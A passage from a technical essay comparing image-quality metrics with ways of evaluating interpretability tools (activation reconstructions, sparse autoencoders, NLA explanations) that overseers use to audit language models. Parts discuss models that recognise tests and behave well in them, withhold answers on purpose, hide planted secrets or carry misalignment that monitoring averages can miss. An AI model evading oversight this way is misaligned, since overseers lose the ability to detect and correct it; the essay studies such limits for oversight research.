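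Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) built *PIPAL*, the first quality dataset to include such images. They made 116 altered versions of each of 250 originals and collected 1.13 million human judgments of similarity to the original. They converted these judgments into ratings with the Elo system from chess, so the difference between two images' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one to the other.

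Every metric did much worse on GAN outputs than on outputs from networks trained for high PSNR. LPIPS's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.73 to 0.48, and that of DISTS fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Several older metrics had beaten LPIPS on the PSNR-trained outputs, and two had also beaten DISTS, but on GAN outputs their correlations fell below both. Gu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to small displacements of detail, which people tolerate. Making LPIPS less sensitive to them raised its correlation on GAN outputs only from 0.49 to 0.51, so displacement explains at most a small part of the drop.

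PIPAL also shows how a field can optimise the wrong metric. Among 12 super-resolution methods, RCAN had the highest PSNR, at 25.2 decibels, and a human rating of 1,455. The GAN-based ESRGAN had the second-lowest PSNR, at 22.5 decibels, but the highest human rating, at 1,534. On the Elo scale, that 79-point gap means people would prefer ESRGAN's image to RCAN's about 61% of the time. Researchers then adopted a new measure, the perceptual index, which scores how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original. RankSRGAN soon beat ESRGAN on that index, but people rated its images lower.

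Newer restoration methods often use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. In *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings for 10,000 outputs from ten diffusion-based methods and 4,000 from four others, then tested 51 versions of existing metrics. The median rank correlation with the ratings was 0.65 on the non-diffusion outputs and 0.27 on the diffusion outputs.

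| Metric | PIPAL, networks trained for PSNR | PIPAL, GANs | DISRQAD, non-diffusion | DISRQAD, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

On diffusion outputs, LPIPS and DISTS have lost nearly all their advantage over PSNR. But the two datasets measure different things. Raters in the DISRQAD study did not see the original, so they judged only how good each image looked. A metric that correctly penalises attractive but false detail would agree with them less. This can't be the whole explanation, because metrics that don't use the original also did worse. The best of them reached 0.43, and a version that Kukuzei and colleagues adapted for super-resolution reached 0.50. A narrower range of quality among the diffusion outputs could also have lowered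 the correlations.

### Small changes that mislead the metric

Carefully chosen, barely visible changes to an image can cause image classifiers to make mistakes, and metrics built from these networks have the same weakness. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 examples from BAPPS in which every rater had chosen the same image, and slightly altered that image to make the metric prefer the other one. This worked on all the metrics they studied, including traditional ones. Most of the attacks used the metric's internal workings, but one needed only its output and changed a single pixel.

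LPIPS can give a small distance between images that look very different and a large distance between images that look almost the same. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed both errors in *E-LPIPS*. They measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the original's pixels towards an unrelated photograph without exceeding that distance. The result looked completely different from the original and was, on average, about 16 times as far from it in pixel distance as the noisy copy. They also made changes that were hard to see but gave an LPIPS distance 3.1 times the average distance between different photographs.

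These failures are partly fixable. E-LPIPS applies the same random shifts, flips and colour changes to both images and averages the distance over many such changes. This reduced the first figure from about 16 to 3.0 and the second from 3.1 to 0.63, without lowering agreement with human judgments. But *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer metric tuned on human comparisons, both remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

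People are unlikely to attack a metric that only ranks finished photographs. But training a network to improve its score on a metric can accidentally find the same blind spots an attacker would exploit, because training favors any change that raises the score.

### Using a metric as the training target

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), who developed DISTS, tested this directly in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They first adjusted the pixels of a damaged image to improve its score against the original, which should have been an easy task because the metric had access to the original. The score improved substantially for all 17 metrics they tried, yet many of the final images looked worse than the starting image. Many of these metrics discard information before comparing the images, so different images can receive nearly the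 same score.

They then used 11 metrics to train networks for denoising, deblurring, super-resolution and compression, and asked 25 people to compare the results. Each metric produced its own kind of fault. Metrics that rely on brightness gradients produced ripples around edges, one based on simple image statistics produced white dots, and another exaggerated contrast. Absolute pixel error blurred fine detail but still did better than many of the more sophisticated metrics. A multi-scale version of SSIM predicts human ratings much better than absolute pixel error on the standard datasets, but it showed no statistically significant advantage on any of the four tasks.

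Training on LPIPS or DISTS gave the best results on every task except denoising, where the networks sometimes preserved noise as if it were texture. A good metric can therefore be a good training target, but how well a metric agrees with people about existing images is a poor guide to whether it will be. Scores on the training metric can't settle this either, because in 43 of 44 cases the network trained on a metric scored better on it than any network trained on another metric, whatever its images looked like.

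Gu and colleagues found a similar problem in a smaller test. They optimised an ESRGAN image for LPIPS or DISTS while holding PSNR fixed, and the resulting images still had serious visible faults. NLA training also optimises its reconstruction score directly, so the verbalizer learns to write whatever text raises that score.

### The perception-distortion theorem

Better metrics could presumably fix some of these failures. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that one conflict would remain even with a better metric. They consider an original image x, a damaged version y, and a restored version r that a method produces from y alone. They assume that y has lost information, so that several originals could have produced it. They then define two quantities:

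- Distortion is the average of Δ(x, r), where Δ is any measure of the difference between the restored image and its own original.
- Perceptual quality is d(p_X, p_R), where p_X is the distribution of natural images, p_R is the distribution of the method's outputs, and d measures how far apart the two distributions are. Lower is better, and 0 means that the outputs are statistically indistinguishable from natural images.

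The second quantity compares the distribution of restored images with that of real images, rather than each restored image with its original. It corresponds to a test in which an observer sees one image and has to say whether it is real or restored. With equal numbers of each, the best possible observer is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1.

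A single pixel can show the conflict between accuracy and realism. Suppose a pixel near an edge was either black (0) or white (1) in the original, and the damaged image gives no clue which. Guessing 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, because the guess is wrong by 1 half the time. Guessing 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25, the lowest expected error possible. But the original pixel is never grey, so an observer can always tell the restored pixel from an original. Over a whole image, the same averaging produces blur.

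The method could instead choose black or white at random. Its outputs would then have the same distribution as the originals, but its error would be 0.5. It could also answer grey with probability q and otherwise choose at random, which gives

squared error = 0.5 − 0.25q

observer's success rate = 0.5 + 0.5q

Reducing the error by 0.05 therefore raises the observer's success rate by 10 percentage points. No method can do better here, because every black or white answer has an expected error of 0.5 and the observer can recognise any other answer as false.

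For the general case, Blau and Michaeli define P(D) as the best perceptual quality available to any method whose average distortion is at most D. Allowing more distortion can only add methods to choose from, so P(D) never gets worse as D rises. The curve is also convex for most common choices of d, because randomly switching between two methods gives the average of their distortions and a perceptual index no higher than the average of their indices. The trade-off is therefore steepest at low distortion, where reducing distortion slightly more can make the output much less realistic.

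These facts alone don't rule out a curve that stays at zero, so the result also depends on showing that the most accurate method usually isn't realistic. Blau and Michaeli prove that no distortion measure reliably makes the most accurate method realistic. If there is a single most accurate method and its outputs match natural images for one kind of data, an arbitrarily small change in the data can destroy the match.

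Avoiding averages doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, Blau and Michaeli restored noisy images of handwritten digits, about one in eleven of which was blank. Minimising squared error gave blurred digits. Always choosing the most probable original gave sharp images, but more of them were blank as the noise increased. They also compared 16 super-resolution methods using six distortion measures, one based on VGG activations, and none was near the best on both accuracy and realism.

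*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) applies the theorem to image compression and concludes that a better distortion measure cannot remove the trade-off, although the choice of measures affects its severity. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended their framework to include how many bits the compressed image may use.

### The price of perfect realism

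For squared error, perfect realism costs at most twice the minimum distortion. To see why, let m be the average of all the originals that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Answering m gives the smallest squared error. Now suppose the method instead draws one of those originals at random, according to the same probabilities. Its outputs have exactly the distribution of natural images. Given y, the true original x and the drawn image r are independent, with the same average and the same spread around it, so

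average of ‖x − r‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + average of ‖r − m‖² = 2 × the minimum

The single pixel follows this rule, with squared errors of 0.25 and 0.5. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels, and ESRGAN's PSNR is 2.7 decibels below RCAN's in the PIPAL data. Perfect realism at most doubles the squared error, and in some problems it increases the error by less.

The same calculation applies to activations. A reconstructor that minimises squared error approximates the average of all the activations that fit a given text. Suppose it reaches a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7, the highest possible from that text. A reconstructor that instead drew one of those activations at random would have an FVE of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The average scores higher, but it may be a vector that the model would never produce.

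### Accurate averages and invented detail

A restoration can be accurate on average but look wrong, like the grey pixel, or look right but be invented, like the pixel that a method colours black or white at random. In the extreme case, a method could ignore the damaged image and return an unrelated photograph, which would be perfectly realistic but give the viewer no information about the scene. Invented detail is usually more dangerous than blur for someone who relies on the result, because blur at least shows where information is missing. Similarly, an NLA explanation can be fluent and specific but make false claims.

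Neither accuracy scores nor realism scores reliably detect invented content. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, asked 200 people to compare 540 images restored by six generative super-resolution methods with their originals and rate how much content had been lost, altered or added. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.16 for PSNR, 0.08 for LPIPS, 0.07 for DISTS and 0.01 for SSIM. In one example, the restoration with the higher PSNR had turned a building into a rock formation. Low correlations are not surprising, because raters were told to ignore differences in sharpness or noise alone, which affect many of these metrics, but they still show that the scores are poor measures of whether the content is true.

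Ryou and colleagues got much better results by checking specific content. Their method uses a model that can answer questions about images to generate questions and short answers about the original, covering things such as objects, text and texture. It then measures how much less probable each answer becomes when the model is given the restored image instead, which detects lost or altered content. It detects additions by checking questions about the restored image against the original. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, compared with 0.50 when the same model rated each pair of images directly.

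They then trained an image network called DINOv3 to predict these scores from the cosine distance between its activations for the two images. The training images came from a different restoration method from the six in the human study. Training raised the correlation between the cosine distance and the human ratings from 0.08 to 0.66. The formula for comparing activations was essentially unchanged, but the network had learned to produce activations that differ when the content does.

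## What an overseer needs to know

Ryou and colleagues generated general questions about each picture because nobody can say in advance what people will want from an ordinary photograph. The purpose of a medical scan is clearer. A radiologist looks at it to find out, for example, whether a tumour is there, and the scan is good if it leads to the right answer. The physicist Harrison Barrett and colleagues built a theory of image quality, task-based assessment, on this idea. According to this theory, anyone who claims that one imaging system is better than another has to specify the task, the observer and the population of cases.

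Quality is then measured by how well the observer performs the task. For detection tasks, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the observer gives a higher suspicion rating to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

A reconstruction can be more similar to the original than another and still be much less useful for a task. For example, a scan of 256 by 256 pixels might contain a lesion of 25 pixels, each 40 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. One method copies the scan exactly but replaces the lesion with healthy-looking tissue. Its mean squared error is 25 × 40² / 65,536 ≈ 0.61, which corresponds to a PSNR of 50 decibels. Another method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every pixel, for an error of 25 and a PSNR of 34 decibels. A radiologist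 looking for the lesion could reach an AUC close to 1 with the noisy scan, where it is still obvious, but could only guess with the first.

### Brain scans and private photographs

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition where something similar happened. An MRI scanner records an image as lines of spatial frequencies. Recording fewer lines shortens the scan, but software then has to fill in the rest. The organisers gave competitors brain scans with only a quarter or an eighth of the data and withheld the complete versions. They used SSIM to choose three finalists in each of three tracks, and six radiologists then ranked the finalists on 18 cases. The radiologists judged how well each image showed the disease, with the complete scan as the reference, whereas those in the previous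 year's competition had judged overall image quality.

The radiologists found false anatomy in the images. One network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another produced a bright line that looked like a cleft of cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the edges of a tumour in the same image. In some cases a network made an abnormality look like a normal vessel or brain fold. Muckley and colleagues report that these images had high SSIM scores, and that they knew of no automatic way to detect such errors.

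SSIM was still useful for picking the winner. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the finalist with the highest SSIM, although one team led by a clear margin throughout, which made agreement easier. SSIM was a poorer guide to whether an image was good enough to use. The winning team's average fell only slightly, from 0.964 with a quarter of the data to 0.952 with an eighth, yet several radiologists said that none of the images made from an eighth of the data would be acceptable. Another team lost about 0.3 in SSIM by making the air around the head almost black, which has no clinical importance.

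Similarity scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a copy scores low but still reveals private information. Some attacks rebuild a private photograph from the gradients (the adjustments a model computes from its training data) that participants share when they train a model together. Researchers usually treat a closer copy as a worse leak. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues tested this assumption in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) by asking people whether they could recognise what the rebuilt pictures showed.

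In one test, researchers attacked 14 image classifiers, using small photographs of animals and everyday objects, and ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked. They compared each metric's ranking with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. SSIM scored 0.29, LPIPS 0.40 and the best metric 0.56. SSIM's ranking therefore matches the human ranking on roughly 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A developer who relied on SSIM could choose the model that leaks more.

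Sun and colleagues also replaced the human observer with an image classifier and counted how often it named the rebuilt pictures correctly. Tau was 0.70 with a classifier that was 82% accurate on ordinary test images, but 0.50 with one that was 65% accurate. Measuring the task directly worked better than most of the similarity scores, as long as the classifier was accurate enough. They add that the definition of a leak depends on the application. For example, if the private fact is how many objects a picture contains, testing whether people can name the objects doesn't measure the leak.

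### Questions for an overseer

For an interpretability tool, the observer is the overseer who reads the tool's output, and the population consists of the models and situations that the overseer has to judge. A reconstruction score comes with a population of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute the fraction of variance explained (FVE) over activations from text like that used in pretraining, which may differ a great deal from the transcripts of an agent at work inside a company. The tasks are questions such as these:

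1. Is a given account of the model true, rather than a close account that is false?
2. Did a stated cause produce this answer?
3. Is a dangerous disposition absent?

An overseer needs an account of what a model is doing that is informative as well as true, and a reason to reject the closest alternatives. Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file, either to free disk space or to hide a mistake. An explanation that mentions only log files and deletion fits both motives, so the overseer can't use it to choose between them. An account can also be true but uninformative. As Denamganaï notes, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï measures how informative an account is by −log₂ μ, where μ is the fraction of activations it is true of. An account that is true of every activation scores 0 bits, and one that is true of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10.

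Questions about causes concern what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing make this precise with multiple-choice questions in which a mark points to a wrong answer. When the model answers wrongly, they remove the mark and run it again, and they count the mark as an influence if the answer changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up but asked whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Removing the mark can still miss an influence, because a model may rely on the mark and yet have made the same mistake without it.

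A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and those conditions may never have come up in testing. A claim that a model lacks a disposition covers every case, so one counterexample can refute it. An overseer who checks n independent cases and finds nothing can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean cases. If the tool detects only half of the instances, the overseer needs about 60,000, and if it never detects the disposition, no number is enough. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

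### Transcript-level and processing-level truths

A transcript-level truth is one that an overseer can establish just by reading the text the model has read, such as the fact that a user is asking about trademark law. A processing-level truth concerns what the model computes, plans or intends. The difference matters for oversight because a tool that reads activations can add information about only some of these truths.

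For transcript-level truths, Denamganaï proves that neither an activation nor an explanation can contain more information than the transcript. Let Y record whether an account is true, T the transcript, h the activation and Z a natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanation. Write I(Y; Z) for the mutual information between Y and Z, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

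The model computes the activation h from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the explanation Z from h alone. Each step can lose information about the text, but neither can add any. An overseer who has the transcript and can use everything in it therefore learns nothing more about the text from the explanation.

Real readers can't use everything in a text, so an explanation may still help them. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the essay alone, so an overseer with access to a strong model has much less to gain from the explanations.

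An overseer can learn more from truths about a model's processing. Imagine two models that give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, one because it lacks the right answer and the other because it was trained to withhold it. Their transcripts are identical, so an overseer can't distinguish the two cases by reading them. The activations may differ, because the models have different weights. Anyone who knew the weights could recompute the activations from the transcript, so on Denamganaï's analysis the only information the activations add is about the weights. That information can include a disposition acquired in fine-tuning.

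A single activation may not contain the fact an overseer needs. The model's later layers also draw on activations at other token positions, so one vector doesn't determine what the model will do. Evidence is mixed on whether an activation shows what caused an answer. Denamganaï reports that, in two open models, a simple linear classifier can detect from an activation whether a hint caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing, who studied a third model, suspect that activations carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If they are right, no improvement in reconstruction would let an NLA provide that information.

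### Why an average hides rare features

Many of the facts that matter most to an overseer arise seldom, and FVE is an average. Suppose a feature, perhaps the model's recognition that it is under test, is active on 1 token in 10,000. On those tokens it carries 5% of the average variance. Write V for the average of ‖x − m‖², the denominator of FVE. A tool that loses this feature and keeps everything else adds 0.05V to the squared error on the tokens where the feature is active, and nothing anywhere else. The average error rises by

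0.0001 × 0.05V = 0.000005V

so FVE falls by 0.000005, for example from 0.7 to 0.699995. Losing an equally strong feature that is active on every token would lower FVE by 0.05, which is 10,000 times as much.

Sampling error would normally hide the smaller drop. If the squared error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1V, then an average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0001V, which is 20 times the effect of losing the feature. Comparing two tools on the same tokens removes part of this noise, but almost any other difference between the tools would change the score by more than five millionths. A larger evaluation could make the drop measurable, but it would not show what was missing.

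Researchers could compute the error only on tokens where the feature is active, where the loss would be about 0.05V and easy to detect. But they would have to know which tokens those are, and an overseer often wants the tool because nobody knows which they are.

Rarity affects training as well. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA for 500 steps with a batch size of 256, using at most 128,000 activations. A feature with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would have appeared about 13 times. The activations came from web text, where features tied to AI agent work could be even rarer. Describing a rare feature when it appears improves the reward, but the verbalizer has few chances to learn to do so.

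Averaging over token positions can dilute a feature in the same way. To save computation on long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing gave NLAs the mean of several neighbouring activations, so a feature present at only one of w positions kept 1/w of its strength. In tests on models with a secret word, which the explanations mentioned mainly at the start of the reply, the word became harder to recover as the window widened. Signs that a model had made something up ran through the whole invented passage, and these became easier to find as the window widened, until it extended past the passage. The best width therefore depends on what the overseer is looking for.

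### What it takes to rule out a hazard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how much argument is needed to support a claim that something is absent. It assesses the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from misalignment confined to particular contexts is low. It also makes claims about safeguards that might stop harm if these judgments are wrong.

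Four kinds of evidence support the claim about pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of the training actually used, and an alignment assessment of the finished models. Anthropic concludes from two of these only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". All four together can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, and adds that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

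METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A risk that is low for this reason may not stay low as models improve. They also judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

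For an interpretability tool, the corresponding requirement is a known detection rate. Suppose an overseer puts the probability that a model has a dangerous disposition at 10%. A tool raises an alarm for 90% of models that have the disposition and for 5% of those that don't. After a clean result, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.012

If the tool flags only 20% of the models with the disposition, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has it from 10% to 8.6%. An FVE of 0.7 is compatible with either tool, so the overseer can't use it to judge how reassuring a clean result should be.

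Other safety measures have a similar problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game them.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

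The fastMRI radiologists could compare the reconstruction with the complete scan and see that a vessel was false. Interpretability researchers also have the exact original activation, but nobody can read it. People can judge whether an explanation sounds plausible or agrees with the transcript, but neither judgment is about the activation itself. Activations therefore have no equivalent of the mean opinion score, or of the human judgments used to set the weights in LPIPS and DISTS.

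When researchers can't verify a tool's output directly, they can check whether it changes when it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't directly verify NLA explanations about whether a model thinks it is being tested, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. They instead rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic and found that the explanations mentioned testing less often.

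In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA explanation mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the explanation to mention mice instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Results like these make it more credible that explanations track something in the model, but a tool could pass both tests and still be wrong about the transcript an overseer is reading.

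Medical physicists can also obtain ground truth by scanning a phantom, an object whose contents they already know. The nearest equivalent is a model in which researchers have planted a secret or a fault. Bazzani and Mossing use models trained to conceal a particular word, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use one that its developers misaligned on purpose. Researchers can count hits and misses on these models, but the detection rate may not carry over to faults that develop unnoticed in ordinary training, because it is less clear that those would leave similar traces.

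Rebuilt activations are easier to evaluate than rebuilt photographs because the model's later layers use activations to compute the next token. Researchers can therefore measure how rebuilt activations affect the model's predictions, a metric called loss recovered, without interpreting any vectors.

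## Small reconstruction errors that change a model's behaviour

To see how a reconstruction affects a model's predictions, researchers swap it in at one layer and compare the next-token probabilities with those from an unmodified run. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p · ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original run and q is its probability after the swap. KL is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. If a model gives two tokens 50% each and the swap changes this to 60% and 40%, the KL is about 0.02 nats.

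### Equal errors with unequal costs

Let e be the error, meaning the rebuilt activation minus the original. When e is small,

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where F is the model's sensitivity matrix at that activation, which statisticians call the Fisher information matrix. It equals JᵀSJ, where J records how strongly each entry of the activation affects each token's score, and S converts changes in score into changes in probability. For a direction u of length 1, the sensitivity is uᵀFu.

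Take two errors of length 0.1, one in a direction with sensitivity 10 and one in a direction with sensitivity 0.1. They cost

½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 nats

½ × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0005 nats

The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so no score based on squared error can distinguish them, even though one does a hundred times as much damage. Squared error would be the right measure only if the model were equally sensitive to errors in every direction.

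The approximation is accurate for small enough errors. In 99 comparisons across 11 models, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found that the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Real reconstruction errors are often larger than the steps in that test, so the formula helps explain why some errors affect behaviour more than others, but it is less reliable for predicting the exact effect of any one error.

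Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, rewrite the same formula as a product:

average KL ≈ ½ × (average sensitivity along the errors) × (mean squared error)

A reconstruction score measures the size of a tool's errors but not how sensitive the model is to them. If one tool has a mean squared error of 0.02 and its errors fall in directions with an average sensitivity of 1, their effect is 0.01 nats. A second tool with half the squared error, 0.01, would have a larger effect of 0.04 nats if its errors fell in directions with an average sensitivity of 8.

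Squared error also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Picozzi points out that an invertible linear change to a layer's activations, with a matching correction in the layers that read them, leaves the model's behaviour the same but alters the distances between activations. The tool described earlier kept an axis with variance 9, lost an axis with variance 1, and scored an FVE of 0.9. Multiplying the lost axis by 3 and dividing the weights that read it by 3 does not change the model's outputs, but both axes now have variance 9 and the tool's FVE drops to 0.5. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls the general problem an "objective-metric mismatch", because SAEs minimise ordinary distance while the model's predictions depend on a different one.

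Bernas and colleagues measured how far reconstruction error can diverge from changes in a model's predictions. They decomposed the activations of seven language models into components, using four standard methods, and then selected components either to reconstruct the activations or to preserve the model's predictions. Selecting for reconstruction kept 73% of the components and left an error equal to 21.5% of the variance. Selecting for predictions kept 6.6% and left an error equal to 95.9% of the variance, an FVE of about 0.04. Yet with the components selected for predictions, the KL was only 2.0% of the model's original loss, compared with 0.9% when selecting for reconstruction, and accuracy fell by 0.80 percentage points, compared with 0.37. These figures are medians over many layers and training stages. They may understate the damage from replacing every activation in a passage, because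 each text contributed only one token position.

Squared error is a much better guide to changes in a model's behaviour when the tools being compared are similar. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found a clean power-law relation between mean squared error and KL when they varied only the size of their SAEs and held L0 fixed. Presumably the model's average sensitivity in the directions of the errors changes little within such a family. The relation failed in some cases when they changed the number of active latents after training. SAEs that keep only the k largest latents also damaged predictions less than other designs with the same squared error. PSNR has much the same limits when used on photographs.

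The relation can also disappear when researchers need more than good average predictions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in the small open model Gemma-3 1B and tests how well the effects of single latents predict the effect of combining them. Across three behaviours, the rank correlation between unexplained variance and selection regret, one measure of bad predictions, was between 0.005 and 0.028. For a score based on the latents' effects on behaviour, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.24, which is modest but clearly better.

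### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

The best-known evidence that SAE errors do unexpected damage comes from a 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee, who replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions. Gurnee also tried replacing each activation with a random point at the same distance from it, which gives the same squared error. The SAE reconstructions raised KL and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap appeared at every layer, and it remained when Gurnee changed only one token's activation, so it did not come just from errors accumulating along the text. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was lower, from 0.9 to 1.7.

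Gurnee called these errors pathological, and the result suggested that SAEs were systematically missing something important. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but questioned the comparison with random errors. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, whereas Gurnee's random errors spread evenly over all directions. Much of that random noise therefore goes in directions the model rarely uses and hardly reacts to.

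They built more realistic errors by taking the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with the same covariance, and scaling it to the same length as the SAE error. These errors generally raised KL about as much as the SAE errors. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

This mostly rebuts the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Squared error is still a poor score, because the realistic noise and the evenly spread noise have the same length but do very different amounts of damage. Gurnee's factor of 2 to 4.5 is therefore better read as a measure of how unevenly GPT-2 reacts to errors in different directions than as a fault peculiar to SAEs.

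Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, whose training minimizes KL rather than squared error alone. These SAEs have large squared errors but little effect on the model's predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors in the same direction, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Low KL at the reconstruction therefore gives little assurance that KL is also low slightly further away.

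### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

If the error consisted of features that an SAE was too small to learn, a larger dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tested whether this was so in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took published SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation.

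The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most layers. Engels and colleagues infer that there are large subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn. They use "linear error" for the part of the error that the map predicts and "nonlinear error" for the rest.

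In the middle layers studied, linear error shrank as the SAE's dictionary grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, the fitted curve levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained. Nonlinear error accounts for about 12.2 percentage points of this, and the other 6.4 are linear error that would remain even in a very large SAE. FVE would then have a ceiling of about 0.81 for SAEs of this kind, although this estimate extrapolates well beyond the sizes anyone has trained.

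The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. They also trained a new SAE on each part separately. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of its target's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable by an automated test. Linear error therefore probably contains more features that an SAE could still learn.

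Larger SAEs also make their largest reconstruction errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. An average over tokens doesn't show this, and an overseer who switches to a larger SAE may find that the same passages are still the hardest to explain.

### Loss recovered

KL compares all the probabilities before and after the swap. The older and still common repair, loss recovered, uses only the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) for the token that actually came next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

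loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unmodified model, L_rebuilt is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. Current papers often report a score based on these losses alongside FVE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, treats recovered performance as the main measure and FVE as secondary.

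The baseline makes the score misleading because setting a whole layer's activations to zero in the model's main pathway cuts off nearly everything that earlier layers computed, which makes L_zero very high. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and L_zero is 12.0. A reconstruction that scores 98% fails to recover 2% of the 9.0 difference, so its loss is 3.18. That increase of 0.18 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 16%. With a less destructive baseline, such as replacing each activation with the mean, L_zero might be 6.0, and the same reconstruction would score 94%.

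Another weakness of loss recovered is that it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% probability, a wrong answer B 50% and a wrong answer C 10%. If substituting the reconstruction switches the probabilities of B and C, the loss does not change and loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.64 nats. This matters because an overseer often wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer.

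### Converting loss into training compute

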